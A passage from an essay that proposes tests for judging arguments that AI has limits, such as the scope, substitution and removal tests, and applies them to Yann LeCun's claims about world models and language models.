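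Other philosophers dispute the theory behind van Inwagen's caution. He follows Yablo in holding that one can learn by imagination that something is possible only by imagining a whole possible world that contains it. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri object that it is far from obvious that there are any possible worlds, although they defend a weaker claim that supports the same practical advice. *Modal epistemology made concrete* defends imagination as a source of evidence, partly because philosophers rely on it so heavily. One can agree that imagining a scene at a Nobel ceremony provides poor evidence about iron without settling this dispute.

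These philosophers are mainly discussing whether something could have happened even under different laws of nature. *The Epistemology of Modality* separates this from physical possibility, which rules out travelling faster than light, and from technological possibility, which rules out getting from Rome to New York in less than three hours. People who argue about AI usually care about physical and technological possibility. Imagining a superintelligence without contradiction shows at most that the idea makes sense. Equally, someone who says AI cannot do something should explain whether the obstacle is physical, like the speed of light, or technological, like the speed of today's aeroplanes.

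### Seven tests for a claimed limit

These tests help to show how strong an argument is. A claim can fail any of them and still be true, because people sometimes give bad arguments for true conclusions.

The scope test is to ask which systems satisfy the premises, since a derived limit holds only for those. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, for example, covers transformers that must answer immediately, but not ones that first write out their working. The test's weakness is that a believer can always say future AI will be different, though that reply is unconvincing until the believer says which premise future AI will break.

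One can also substitute "a person" for "a machine" throughout the argument. If the argument then rules out something that people do, it contains a mistake. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem fails this test, because children learn to behave like people. A sceptic can sometimes answer that people don't satisfy the premises, for instance because evolution gives children a head start.

The removal test checks whether a conclusion still follows without the premises known only from human beings, since those are the premises open to the charge of anthropocentrism. Kelly's point about waiting for cells to age survives, because cells take just as long to age whoever is watching, but the novelist's point about childhood does not. The test may throw out good evidence, though. Language models learn from human writing, so facts about people are sometimes relevant to them.

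A real limit on performance may be far above what people can do, so anyone who says that AI cannot surpass people has to explain why the limit is at the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that some forecasting error is irreducible, but they hadn't measured how much. People do reach the limit in some tasks. Most adults can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, for example, and no machine can play better than that.

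Many genuine limits involve a resource that runs out, such as time, energy, memory or information. Once a sceptic names the resource, such as measurement accuracy in weather forecasting, others can calculate the limit. But the calculation can be correct and still mislead, as Campbell's did for his moon rocket. Some limits don't involve a shortage. For example, no amount of memory would let anyone build the perfect checker that Turing ruled out.

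A sceptic should also name a result that would prove the claim wrong. Otherwise nobody can use it to predict anything. Quattrociocchi and colleagues did this when they listed poor long-horizon reasoning as a consequence of their theory, and later systems provided evidence against that prediction. This test is too strict for mathematics, because a sound proof has no counterexamples. A critic has to look for a mistake in the reasoning instead.

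Symmetry means applying the same objection to the opposite claim. Yudkowsky called the everyday scale of intelligence parochial, but he took the far end of his own scale from novels. Both sides can have the same fault without being equally likely to be wrong, because one may have better evidence of other kinds.

### LeCun and world models

In January 2026, Yann LeCun said in Davos that nobody will reach human-level intelligence by training language models, or by training on text alone. This claim is separate from his view that no mind is general. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that LeCun thinks current systems cannot build a "world model", which would let them predict what is likely to happen next and connect causes with effects. As evidence, he said that AI can pass the bar exam and write code, but we have no domestic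 robots or level-five cars, which would drive themselves anywhere.

LeCun has not changed his mind since. In Seoul in October, he said that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). His company, AMI Labs, is trying to build world models from video. Some video models predict every pixel of the next frame, while his are meant to predict at a more abstract level. Such a model might predict that a glass falling off a table will break without predicting the position of every splinter.

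At Davos he said "I cannot imagine that we can build agentic systems" that lack the ability to predict what their actions will lead to. (An agentic system is one that acts to achieve a goal.) His wording invites the charge of anthropocentrism, but the claim doesn't rest only on what he can imagine. Planning involves choosing actions for their likely results, so a planner that can predict nothing is close to a contradiction in terms.

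LeCun explained the point by describing how people plan, but it doesn't depend on people, so it passes the removal test. Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a version of it in 2025, showing that in certain simplified environments, any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings. LeCun's opponents can use the same proof. If language models do well enough at a wide range of long tasks, that is a reason to think they already have world models.

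The doubtful premise is therefore that language models cannot predict consequences, and experiments on small models give evidence both for and against it. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It developed an internal record of the board, and when the researchers altered that record, the model predicted moves that were legal in the altered position. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models gave almost perfect directions, but the street map implied by their answers contained impossible roads, and they did much worse when they had to handle detours.

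Korea JoongAng Daily's *Scientists weigh what AI really knows at Daesung science forum* reports a similar doubt from the mathematician Kim Jae-kyoung. He compares today's AI to Johannes Kepler, who worked out that planets move in ellipses but not why, which Newton later explained. Kim cites a study of what happens when two genes change at once, in which adding the known effects of each change predicted the outcome better than five celebrated AI models did. This is good evidence that AI can do badly when data are scarce. But the comparison with Kepler does not support a limit below the human level, because Kepler was human.

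LeCun's best-known illustration depends much more on people. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his argument that small children learn more about their surroundings by looking than even the largest chatbot can from all the text on the internet. The Vietnamese-language article *"Bố già AI" bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* gives his figures. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens of roughly three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 100 terabytes in total.

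The substitution test shows what is wrong with this comparison. Children born blind receive none of that visual data, yet they grow up with ordinary human intelligence. They do hear, touch things and move about, so a mind may still need some contact with the world, but it evidently doesn't need 100 terabytes of pictures. Terabytes are also a poor measure of how much anyone can learn, because one second of a child's view usually looks much like the next.

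LeCun argues that language models are limited by the information in text. That is plausible for some skills, since people rarely write down how hard to grip a wet plate. But developers can also train models on video and on recordings from robots, and Google has trained its Gemini models on images, sound and video as well as text since the first version. This limit therefore doesn't apply to every system that people call a language model. LeCun would say that the usual methods of learning from video are wrong too, but he needs a separate argument for that.

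His argument also gives no reason to think AI is limited to the human level in every task. He said at Davos that language is easy, and Dina reports that he thinks language models handle sequences of symbols well. Mathematics consists largely of symbols, so his view is compatible with AI's success in original mathematics. His argument applies best to tasks such as loading a dishwasher, which language models did badly when controlling a simulated robot.

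The claim can be refuted, because LeCun named household robots and level-five self-driving cars as things current AI has not given us. He would be wrong if a language model could run a robot in a kitchen it had never seen. But both sides should agree beforehand on what counts as a language model. If the robot's model had learned from video as well as text, LeCun might call it a world model, while his opponents might still call it a language model.

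LeCun has also endorsed a different standard. The Decoder reports that he denied that current language models are intelligent, citing a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget that intelligence is what you do when you don't know. The ARC-AGI-3 games test nearly this ability, and the best models now do very well on them when they can keep their reasoning. LeCun should count that as evidence against his view of current models, although success at simple grid games is little evidence of how a model would do in a kitchen.

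People who expect rapid progress in AI can make a similar mistake. Someone who expects AI to master housework soon because it has mastered mathematics is ranking tasks by how hard people find them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted at Davos that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five. Those forecasts don't depend on robots, so LeCun's point about the physical world doesn't rebut them. Hassabis took a position in between, saying that current systems were nowhere near human level but that one or two more breakthroughs might be enough.

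LeCun has a reasonable case that text alone prepares a model poorly for physical work, but he has not shown that language models which also learn from video and robots will fail at it. The charge of anthropocentrism is fair against his comparison with a toddler, but not against his argument about planning.

### Stating the charge so that someone can answer it

Someone accused of thinking only of humans can do little except deny it. If they can't picture a machine doing something, it is better to ask whether they have found a contradiction in the idea or only failed to imagine it. They can answer that question, and explain the contradiction if they have found one.

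When someone argues that AI has a limit, the critic should identify the premise that rests only on evidence about humans, explain why a machine might be different, and say what result would prove the critic wrong. A critic of LeCun might say, "You think a machine has to watch the world because toddlers do. But blind children learn without watching, and a machine can read far more descriptions of falling objects than any child will ever hear. If models trained only on text keep improving but still can't predict what happens when someone pulls the bottom book from a pile, I'll accept that you were right about text."

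LeCun could reply that blind children learn by touch, which a model trained only on text cannot do, or propose a harder experiment than the pile of books. Without a good reply, he would lose one reason for his view, but the critic would still have to answer his argument about planning, which doesn't involve toddlers.
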